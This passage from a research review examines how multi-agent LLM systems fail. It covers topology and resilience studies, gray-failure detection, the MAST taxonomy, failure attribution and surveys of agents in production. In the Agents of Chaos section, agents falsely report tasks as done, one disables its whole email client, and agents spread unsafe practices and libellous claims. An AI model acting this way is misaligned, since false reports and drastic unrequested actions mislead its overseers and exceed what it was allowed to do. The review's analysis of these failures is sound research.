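| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Contradicting itself | 12–19% | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| Numbers drifting by more than 5% | 21–24% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Leaving out established information | 16–25% | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3% | 2% |

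Orchestrators and peers both reduced omissions, probably because another agent could notice that something was missing. Independent agents had no such check. Hybrids had the most ways to communicate and also the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12%. The omissions in this table concern facts that had already come up during the run, so a contract clause that an agent read and never mentioned would probably not count. These figures therefore don't show that an orchestrator would have found the filters.

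### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success from the language model's general ability, the task and measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The measures of coordination, including error amplification, therefore improved the predictions very little.

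The model was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held out from fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% doesn't show how well the model would choose for a new kind of work.

Kim and colleagues conclude from the results that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The planning game and software engineering fit this rule, but the other evidence is mixed. Peers did slightly better than a single agent with office software, even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Orchestrated teams did worse than a single agent at the command line, where it succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term for this rule is no longer clearly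 significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant mainly shows that systems succeed more often on tasks that are easy for a single agent.

### A single agent with a team's budget

None of the four teams was a pipeline. A Stanford University study did include sequential chains among its five team designs, as well as debates. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* that the researchers gave a single agent and each team the same amount of computation. They used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two multi-step reasoning benchmarks. The single agent was almost always the best or as good as the best. Debate was the strongest team design.

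The researchers attribute the single agent's advantage to the information that teams lose at handoffs. Information theory has a standard result that makes the point precisely, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the source material and *M* a message that an agent writes from *X* alone. If *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how much *X* reveals about *Y*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

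A summary of a contract can't reveal more about whether an order needs approval than the contract does, and it may reveal less.

The inequality limits what a perfect reader could learn, but language models overlook relevant passages in long texts, especially in the middle. A message that contains less information than its source can therefore be more useful, because the next agent is more likely to use what it contains. When the Stanford researchers heavily corrupted the input text, structured teams beat the single agent, apparently because dividing the work helped them pick out the relevant information. Teams also gained more when the underlying models were weaker. The Decoder's report doesn't give the size of these advantages.

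The inequality also assumes that both readers start from the same material. In Kim and colleagues' financial benchmark, the agents had to find their material first, and three agents may find documents that one agent would miss. The Stanford tests covered reasoning over text but not tool use, so the two studies' findings can both be correct. A team has more to gain from collecting information that one agent would miss than from sharing information that one agent could have read.

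### When more links help

Some researchers have concluded that denser networks of agents resist faults better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had groups of agents answer questions over three rounds. In the second and third rounds, each agent saw the previous answers of the agents linked to it, and a majority vote settled the final answer. To simulate faults, the researchers replaced each agent's answer in each round with a random one, with probability *p*. If *F*(*p*) is the group's accuracy at that fault rate, its resilience is

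*R* = (1/*F*(0)) ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*

A group that kept its fault-free accuracy at every fault rate would score 1. The formula divides by *F*(0), the accuracy without faults, so a group can have high resilience and still be wrong most of the time.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested 30 randomly drawn networks of agents on predicting valid chess moves and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. They then trained a model to design networks and adjusted each agent's instructions to suit its position. After these changes, extra links made little difference. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and chess, tripling the links raised resilience from 0.79 to 0.80 with ten agents and from 0.82 to 0.84 with 20.

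Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested groups in which six of seven agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini they labelled "honest". They called the six "malicious", although these agents answered the questions normally and weren't trying to deceive anyone. They report that language models far exceed the classical limit for "Byzantine" faults, in which a machine may send any message, including lies. Classical methods can tolerate such faults only in fewer than a third of the machines.

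The table gives the share of correct answers from the seven agents before and after they exchanged messages. The safety questions test whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

| Arrangement | Mathematics | Safety |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 63% → 81% | 27% → 74% |
| Chain | 63% → 69% | 23% → 46% |
| Star, stronger model at the centre | 64% → 87% | 34% → 94% |
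| Star, weaker model at the centre | 71% → 74% | 23% → 34% |

The mathematics results are less impressive than they might seem for a group with six malicious members. The fully linked group averaged 63%, so even if GPT-4o-mini got every question right, the weaker agents must have been right at least 57% of the time. The safety results are more striking because most agents started out wrong on those questions and many changed their answers. Each figure comes from only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

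Putting the stronger model where all the others could receive its output helped in both tasks. The best arrangement was a star, which has far fewer links than the fully connected group.

### Agreement without a right answer

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied much larger groups, of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents. The agents play a game in pairs in which each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To keep the simulation affordable, the researchers used tables of how often each of four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, chooses each word after each possible history.

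With three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, agreement took up to 12 times as long. The researchers then added committed agents that always say the less popular word, and measured how many it takes to convert a population that has settled on the other one. When they placed these agents at random, fully connected populations took the most committed agents to convert in five of eight comparisons. With Phi-4, for example, converting a population from its preferred word took 29% of agents when every agent could meet every other and 13% when each had four neighbours. The pattern reversed in one comparison with Llama.

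This may happen because a small neighbourhood can contain a high share of committed agents by chance. If 16% of agents are committed and each agent has four random neighbours, about 12% of agents will have committed agents as at least half their neighbours, so the new word can become established in small groups. An agent that can meet 10,000 others will almost never have such an unrepresentative set of partners.

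The game has no right answer, so this stability can preserve a false consensus as well as a true one. A minority that was right would face the same threshold for changing the consensus as one that was wrong.

### Why the results seem to disagree

These experiments seem to conflict with the contagion research, in which more links gave a false claim more ways to spread. The studies differ in the kind of fault, the share of faulty agents and the outcome they measured.

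| Study | Fault | Faulty agents | Outcome | Effect of more links |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | Random answers | 0% to 100% | Accuracy of the vote | Helpful, though sometimes slight |
| Zheng and colleagues | A weaker model's answers | Six of seven | Accuracy of each agent | Helpful if they lead to the better model |
| Passaro and colleagues | One fixed word | Varied | Which word wins | Usually protect the existing word |
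| Niu and colleagues | One planted claim | One of six | Agents that adopt the claim | More adoptions |

The results depend a good deal on the kind of fault. Suppose that ten agents answer a question with ten options, four are right, and the other six choose at random. The right option gets 4.6 votes on average and each wrong one gets 0.6, so an agent that reads all ten answers can easily see which option is most popular. If the six faulty agents all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by six votes to four. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested random faults, so their results provide little evidence about models that share a gap in knowledge.

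Links aren't always harmful when agents share an error. The committed agents in the word game all push the same word, yet a fully connected population resisted them best in most comparisons. As long as the committed agents are a small enough minority, the other agents learn how unpopular the word is by meeting many agents.

The share of faulty agents explains less by itself. Links between agents helped when six of seven were weak, but they also spread a claim that only one agent had started with. Much depends on whether agents can recognise a better answer. The weaker models could apparently often do this with the safety questions, but they could not have done it with a plausible figure from a contract they hadn't read.

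A claim can reach more agents without changing the group's decision. In the test by Niu and colleagues, fewer than three of the six agents held the planted claim on average, even when all six were linked, so a majority vote would often still have rejected it. If any agent that adopted the claim could act on it alone, the claim would be dangerous even if it reached only a few agents.

None of the four designs tests an omission, such as the missing clause about filters in the pump purchase.

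### Faults at the centre

The studies agree more closely about the influence of well-connected agents. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, a few hubs had up to 100 links, while about half the agents had four or five. To convert the population, committed agents needed to make up a median of 3% of it when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they were at the edges. The same pattern appears in the star networks of Zheng and colleagues and in the contagion experiments that started an error at a supervisor.

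An orchestrator is a hub by design, so it can check every agent's work. This is probably why it cut omissions so much in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. But its own mistakes also reach every agent.

The orchestrator doesn't have to be the strongest model in the team. In a further test on web research, Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, teams did better with a weaker orchestrator and stronger workers than the other way round. With Anthropic's models, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers also beat a team using only the stronger model, 42% to 32%. On average, though, mixed orchestrated teams did worse than uniformly strong ones. The weaker orchestrators in these tests, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, were still competent models.

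Giving more weight to confident agents can also let the best-informed one lead, but it works only as well as confidence is measured. Zheng and colleagues had each agent adopt the answer of any neighbour that was more confident. When they measured confidence with a program trained to recognise correct answers from a model's internal activations, the share of correct agents in the fully linked group rose from 14% to 100% on both tasks. In a star with a weaker model at the centre, it rose only to 29%, or two agents of seven, because the one good answer reached the centre but spread no further. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the share of correct agents in the fully linked group rose only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions, a much worse result than with ordinary discussion.

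### Agents that get worse without crashing

A faulty agent often keeps sending messages on time and in the right format, even if its context is corrupted, its memory is out of date or one of its tools is broken. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this a gray failure, a term from cloud computing. They built a peer mesh that tries to detect such agents and route work around them.

MeshHeal gives every output a quick review and doubtful ones a slower review. Before anyone uses an agent's output, a neighbour with the same expertise scores it three times from 0 to 1. If the median score is 0.40 or lower, or the scores vary widely, two reviewers discuss the output and score it again. If the new score is too low, they write a replacement. In a check of these replacements, they corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers (47%) and spoiled one of 32 right ones (3%).

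The slower process looks for agents that have become persistently worse. For each output, it subtracts the agent's score from its neighbours' usual score on similar work. The average of this shortfall over the last eight outputs is *x̄*. If *m* is the median of the healthy neighbours' own average shortfalls and *p*₂₅ is their 25th percentile, the test value is

*z* = (*x̄* − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*₂₅, 0.10)

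When *z* reaches 1.2, the committee reviews everything the agent produces. When *z* is 2 or higher twice in a row, the mesh stops sending the agent ordinary work. It still sends an occasional test job so that the agent can return if it has recovered.

Chen and colleagues tested six agents on tasks that each require two kinds of expertise, held by different agents. Partway through, they replaced the model behind two of the agents with one that has only a billion parameters. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

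| System | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and a vote) | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC (three teams and a vote) | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS (routing by reputation) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet (routing by past results) | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
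| AutoGen (one manager) | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

MeshHeal's main advantage over Symphony was its lower token use. In a longer test on mathematics problems, with agents that degraded and recovered at different times, the two scored almost the same (81.2% and 80.6%), but MeshHeal used less than half as many tokens. It took an average of 8 tasks to isolate one of the degraded agents and 12 to isolate the other. After they recovered, it took about 45 tasks to restore each to full trust. MeshHeal also isolated every degraded agent in networks of up to 576 agents, a third of which were degraded. In those tests, a sparse network with less than 1% of the possible links did as well as a fully connected one (81.4% and 80.8%).

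One of the two degraded agents was AutoGen's manager, which every task had to pass through, so AutoGen's low score is not a fair measure of orchestrators in general. In the longer test, which separates the two faults, AutoGen scored 66% when only a worker was degraded and 14% when only the manager was. An orchestrated system could avoid much of this loss if it could replace a failing manager.

The degraded agents were also easy to spot. In an audit, their outputs scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents. If the healthy agents' shortfalls are close to zero and vary little, a difference that large gives a *z* of about 8. But if an agent handled ordinary cases well and failed that badly on one exception among eight outputs, its *z* would be about 1, too low even to put it under watch. The faster review could still catch that failure if the reviewer recognised it.

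Comparing agents with their peers also can't reveal a gap that all the peers share, because no agent then falls short of the others. The method needs several agents with the same expertise, so it can't be used in a pipeline with one agent for contracts and one for policy.

Chen and colleagues also found a problem with experiments that divide expertise, as researchers often do, by giving every agent the same model and assigning each a speciality in its instructions. When they told agents that they were unreliable outside their speciality, the agents remained fairly good at other work. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy outside its speciality fell only from 74% to 68%, and its accuracy within its speciality also fell, from 71% to 67%. A task sent to the wrong "specialist" may therefore succeed anyway, which hides the routing mistake. For this reason, Chen and colleagues gave each healthy agent a strong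 model for work within its speciality and a weak one for everything else.

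## Evidence from execution records and systems in use

In more than 1,600 traces of ordinary runs, where nobody had planted an error, the most common failures were repeating steps, acting against the agent's own reasoning and failing to notice that a task was finished. Annotators rarely found an agent withholding necessary information, but omissions are hard to see in a trace. A survey of companies suggests that most use fixed workflows in which a person intervenes within ten steps, which limits how far an error can spread unchecked.

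### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a scheme they call MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). About half of the traces come from programming tasks and a quarter from mathematics.

| Group | Failure | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design (44%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
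| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
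| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The names of the groups can be misleading. Two fifths of the "misalignment between agents" consists of agents acting against their own reasoning, which an agent can also do when working alone.

To build the scheme, six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong without starting from a list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

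*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes from at most 15 traces, labeled by people who had just discussed the definitions. On two frameworks not used to develop the scheme, agreement was 0.79.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts, it agreed with them on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here since most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts found, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not found.

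### What the shares describe

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures in the collection, not the chance that a run will fail in a given way. They also depend on which systems the researchers ran. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that simulate software companies, supplied 46% of the traces, while three of the others supplied only 30 each.

Weak models also have a disproportionate influence. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, runs with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama averaged 6.9 kinds of failure, compared with 2.5 for runs with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

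The framework had a large effect on how agents failed, even with the same model. With Qwen2.5-Coder, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. MetaGPT did worse at verification, with missing or incomplete checks in 51 of its runs compared with 16 of ChatDev's. These results support Cemri and colleagues' view that many failures come from a system's design and not just from the model.

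*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up to MAST, argues that developers should derive a list of failures from each system's traces, because a general list can't cover every system's tools, roles and subject matter.

### Failure rates from 41% to 86.7%

Cemri and colleagues also report that the systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They caution against comparing these rates, because the systems did different tasks. Building simple games is easier than answering open-ended research questions on the web, so a lower failure rate doesn't show that a system's agents cooperate better.

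The rates come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. The rates also don't measure compounding. The researchers didn't have a single agent do the same tasks, as the controlled comparisons of architectures did, so they can't show that dividing the work caused the failures.

The labels don't measure compounding either, because they identify the kinds of failure in a trace without linking one failure to the next. *MAADBench* (2026) therefore adds a category called "error propagation" for steps that fail because an earlier step did. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses MAST to describe failed runs but does not treat the labels as causes.

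Nobody appears to have repeated the full study with newer models, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to runs by three of them and compared the failed runs with the successful ones.

| Model | Incorrect checks, failed runs | Incorrect checks, successful runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

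Incorrect checking had the largest difference in frequency between failed and successful runs of any kind of failure. Repeating steps, the most common failure in the original collection, was a much weaker sign that a run had failed. With Gemini, it appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

Cemri and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about verification. They found faulty checks in many successful runs and classed such checks as non-fatal, but they described withheld information as critical because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. But the percentages behind this comparison are consistent with only 30 runs per framework. Withheld information appeared in one failed run each for ChatDev and MetaGPT, which is too few to show that it is especially dangerous.

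### What the fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues used MAST to look for ways to improve ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In some runs, a subordinate agent ended a discussion before the chief executive agreed. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told reviewers to look for cases specific to the task. As a separate fix, they changed the topology so that work went back for revision, up to a maximum number of rounds, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews.

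The original system succeeded on 25% of a set of 32 programming tasks. The new instructions raised this to 34.4%, and the new topology to 40.6%. These are gains of three and five tasks, so chance could account for much of the difference. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, success rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new instructions and 91.5% with the new topology.

The researchers also tested two changes to a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems, using 200 problems and six repetitions. With GPT-4, clearer instructions that included a verification step raised accuracy from 85% to 90%. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from 84% to 89%. A dedicated verifier can help, but in these tests it did not clearly outperform better instructions.

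### Missing facts in a trace

The 0.85% share for withheld information is weak evidence that undelivered knowledge is a minor problem, because most of the systems gave agents little private knowledge to withhold. The clearest exception was a set-up based on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in which each agent had the documentation for one service, but this set-up supplied only 30 of the 1,642 traces.

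In one of those traces, an agent that handled a phone service had the required format for usernames but didn't pass it on to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't request it. The supervisor's login attempts failed repeatedly, and the task failed. An annotator could see the omission because of the failed logins.

The pump purchase produces no such sign. To find the omission, an annotator would have to compare the contract with the summary, add up the cost of the filters and check the total against the purchasing policy. An annotator who did notice it might label it in any of several ways because, as Cemri and colleagues point out, missing information can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the history.

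Agents that work for different people or companies may have more information to withhold. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate list of failures for such agents, because the agents in each system studied for MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some failures on the new list can occur only when agents hold private information or answer to different principals.

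### Mistakes in debates that end well

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The successful debates were annotated blind to their outcome.

At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Successful and failed debates had the same rate of reasoning errors, 35%, and nearly the same rate of errors in using tools or evidence. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. They settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% and 8%, respectively.

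The recovery figures partly reflect how failure is defined, since a group that corrects its wrong answer no longer counts as a failure. The figures for reasoning errors are more informative and suggest that successful groups made mistakes about as often as failed ones, although the labels don't show how serious each mistake was.

Pitre and colleagues also recorded whether the majority answer was right before and after each debate. We can calculate repair and harm rates for the majority answer from the shares they reported.

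| Questions | Right before | Right after | Repair rate | Harm rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| FinQA (finance) | 37% | 48% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 41% | 61% | 42% | 12% |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 21% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54% | 66% | 29% | 3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7% | 63% | 61% | 5% |
| Ethics (moral judgments) | 71% | 62% | 11% | 17% |
| All | 39% | 56% | 34% | 9% |

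Debate raised accuracy on five of the six sets. It lowered accuracy on moral judgments, because the agents started with more right answers and changed them to wrong ones at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. The starting figure for medicine is suspiciously low, perhaps because many agents gave no usable answer in the first round. Even where debate helped, a correct minority was more likely to be overruled than to persuade the group. Across all the debates, correct individuals changed the group's answer in 5.8% of cases and failed to in 13.5%.

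Pitre and colleagues came closer than MAST to measuring compounding, because they recorded the order in which errors appeared. After a group had agreed too early, it went on to ignore a tool's result in only 12% of debates, but that was 2.8 times the rate for comparable groups at the same stage. After a group had ignored a tool's result, it went on to agree too early 71% of the time, 1.4 times as often as expected. These patterns don't prove that one error caused the other, since a hard question could lead to both.

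Letting agents search for information made the biggest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets of questions that require several documents. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

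After a group of agents fails to recover, a developer still needs to find out which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether language models can work this out from a trace. Its data set, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Software assembled 126 of the systems automatically, and people designed the other, a team of five agents called Magentic-One.

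The test defines the mistake to look for by a thought experiment. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run *τ*, correct what one agent did at one step, and adjust all the later steps to follow correctly from that change. If *τ*′ is the resulting run, the original mistake is decisive when

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

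Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and they settled those by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then had models label the same failures using three methods. A model could read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contained the mistake.

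The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were also too inaccurate to be useful.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since proposed many specialised methods, including *ASCon* (2026) and *StepFinder* (2026), though *StepFinder* still describes existing methods based on language models as too inaccurate at finding the step at fault. Accuracy at naming the agent can also overstate how well a method works. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong step among that agent's many. In a system where one agent wrote most of the messages, a method could score well by always blaming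 that agent.

### Blame when every step looks reasonable

The definition of a decisive mistake fits the pump purchase awkwardly because two steps meet it. The order could have waited for the finance director if either the contract agent had mentioned the filters or the policy agent had asked about other obligations. Under the tie-breaking rule, the contract agent is at fault because it acted first.

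Yet the contract agent's summary was accurate. If its instructions were to report the price, quantity and delivery date, it did what its designer asked. The mistake would then be in the instructions, and no step in the trace would obviously need correcting.

The definition also favours early steps because it assumes that later agents would respond correctly to the change. If the policy agent didn't know that filters count towards the limit, restoring the clause to the summary would not have stopped the order, because the agent would have ignored the clause. Someone would have had to correct both agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that methods for naming one agent and one step could be extended to chains of causes, which would suit such cases better.

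*AgentRx* (2026) instead looks for the first failure from which a run can't recover. Which failure that is depends on the topology as well as on what the agents did. In the fixed pipeline, the omission becomes unrecoverable once the contract agent finishes, because no later agent sees the contract. In a peer mesh, the policy agent could ask about the contract until the order went out.

### Six agents with email and chat accounts

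Most traces come from benchmarks, where each task ends after a single run. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) instead studied six agents that ran continuously. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, access to a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary requests and tried to trick them.

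The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong, including unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous claims with each other. It also reports failed attempts, including one in which agents coordinated over suspicious requests. Contact between agents could therefore spread bad behaviour or help them resist it.

In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not. One agent lacked a tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect confidential information, without reliably checking that the information was gone. An agent's owner can inspect the account after such a report, but another agent that receives only the message "deleted" would probably believe it and continue, so the group would not notice the failure.

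Shapira and colleagues judge that the agents could carry out well-defined parts of a task but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their competence. That would make them poor at deciding when to involve a person.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Many of the researchers were deliberately trying to cause them, and a single success was enough for a case study. The study also provides little evidence about agents that work together for long periods without people, because people started most of the agents' actions and software faults often prevented scheduled tasks from running.

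### How companies limit their agents

Companies seem to give agents much less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Their data cover single agents as well as groups.

In 68% of the surveyed systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% they took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used predefined workflows. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in an isolated environment with strict checks. There seems to be no reliable count of peer meshes in use, but at most four of these 20 teams' systems could have been peer meshes.

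Some companies do give agents more freedom to divide up work. Meiklejohn (2026) notes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that Anthropic had a multi-agent research system in production by 2025. In his view, developers had also learned by then that using several agents was the wrong approach for focused programming.

Short runs and frequent checks limit how many handoffs an error can pass through before a person sees the result, but that person may still miss the error. One team in the interviews automates requests for medical insurance approval with a fixed sequence of steps: looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks. Like the finance director in the pump purchase, a person who sees only the final recommendation could miss a condition that an earlier step dropped.

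The teams reported three recurring problems with reliability:

- Their tests covered too few cases, so they relied on experts to review the results.
- Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data.
- Older computer systems and security rules restricted what agents could do.

The second problem is the closest to a failure of cross-domain judgment, although combining text with images, for example, is different from combining law with finance. Only 18% of survey respondents said they used agents to reduce the need for expertise from several fields, compared with 80% who wanted higher productivity.

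Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Companies with failed projects may have been less willing to take part. They present the results as evidence of how developers approach these problems, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Companies may also have given agents more freedom since then, as models have improved.

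### Failures without a denominator

A list of failures can't show how risky a system is without a count of the runs that went well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the mix of failures in one study as a base rate, because the mix reflects that study's tasks, systems and permissions. Its author made a list of failures for his own experiments, but it omitted the ones that dominated his traces.

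The figures for Gemini 3 Flash show why the missing count matters. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, a run with an incorrect check has an 83% chance of having failed. If only one run in ten fails, the chance is 34%. A company could not tell from the two percentages alone whether an incorrect check should stop the work.

Records from companies also lack controls. Teams that keep agents on short, fixed workflows may do so because their tasks are risky, or because earlier versions failed. Comparing their failure rates with those of less restricted agents would mix the effect of the workflow with the difficulty of the tasks. None of the surveys or case studies here compares the same tasks under both arrangements.

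Silent failures are the least likely to appear in any record. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one in a forecasting pipeline. Early stages supplied little real evidence, later stages didn't check whether the evidence was substantial, and the pipeline still gave a confident probability. The researchers could see this because they had the record of every stage. Cemri and colleagues had to leave Manus, a commercial agent service, out of their study because it doesn't publish full traces.

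A company with complete traces still has to know which ones to read. Benchmarks come with answers that show which runs failed, but 75% of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark for their own work. They found that in insurance, a mistake may come to light only later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval. The company that bought the pumps might not notice a problem until the first invoice for filters arrived, and its accountants might then record an overspend without tracing it to a summary that left out a clause.
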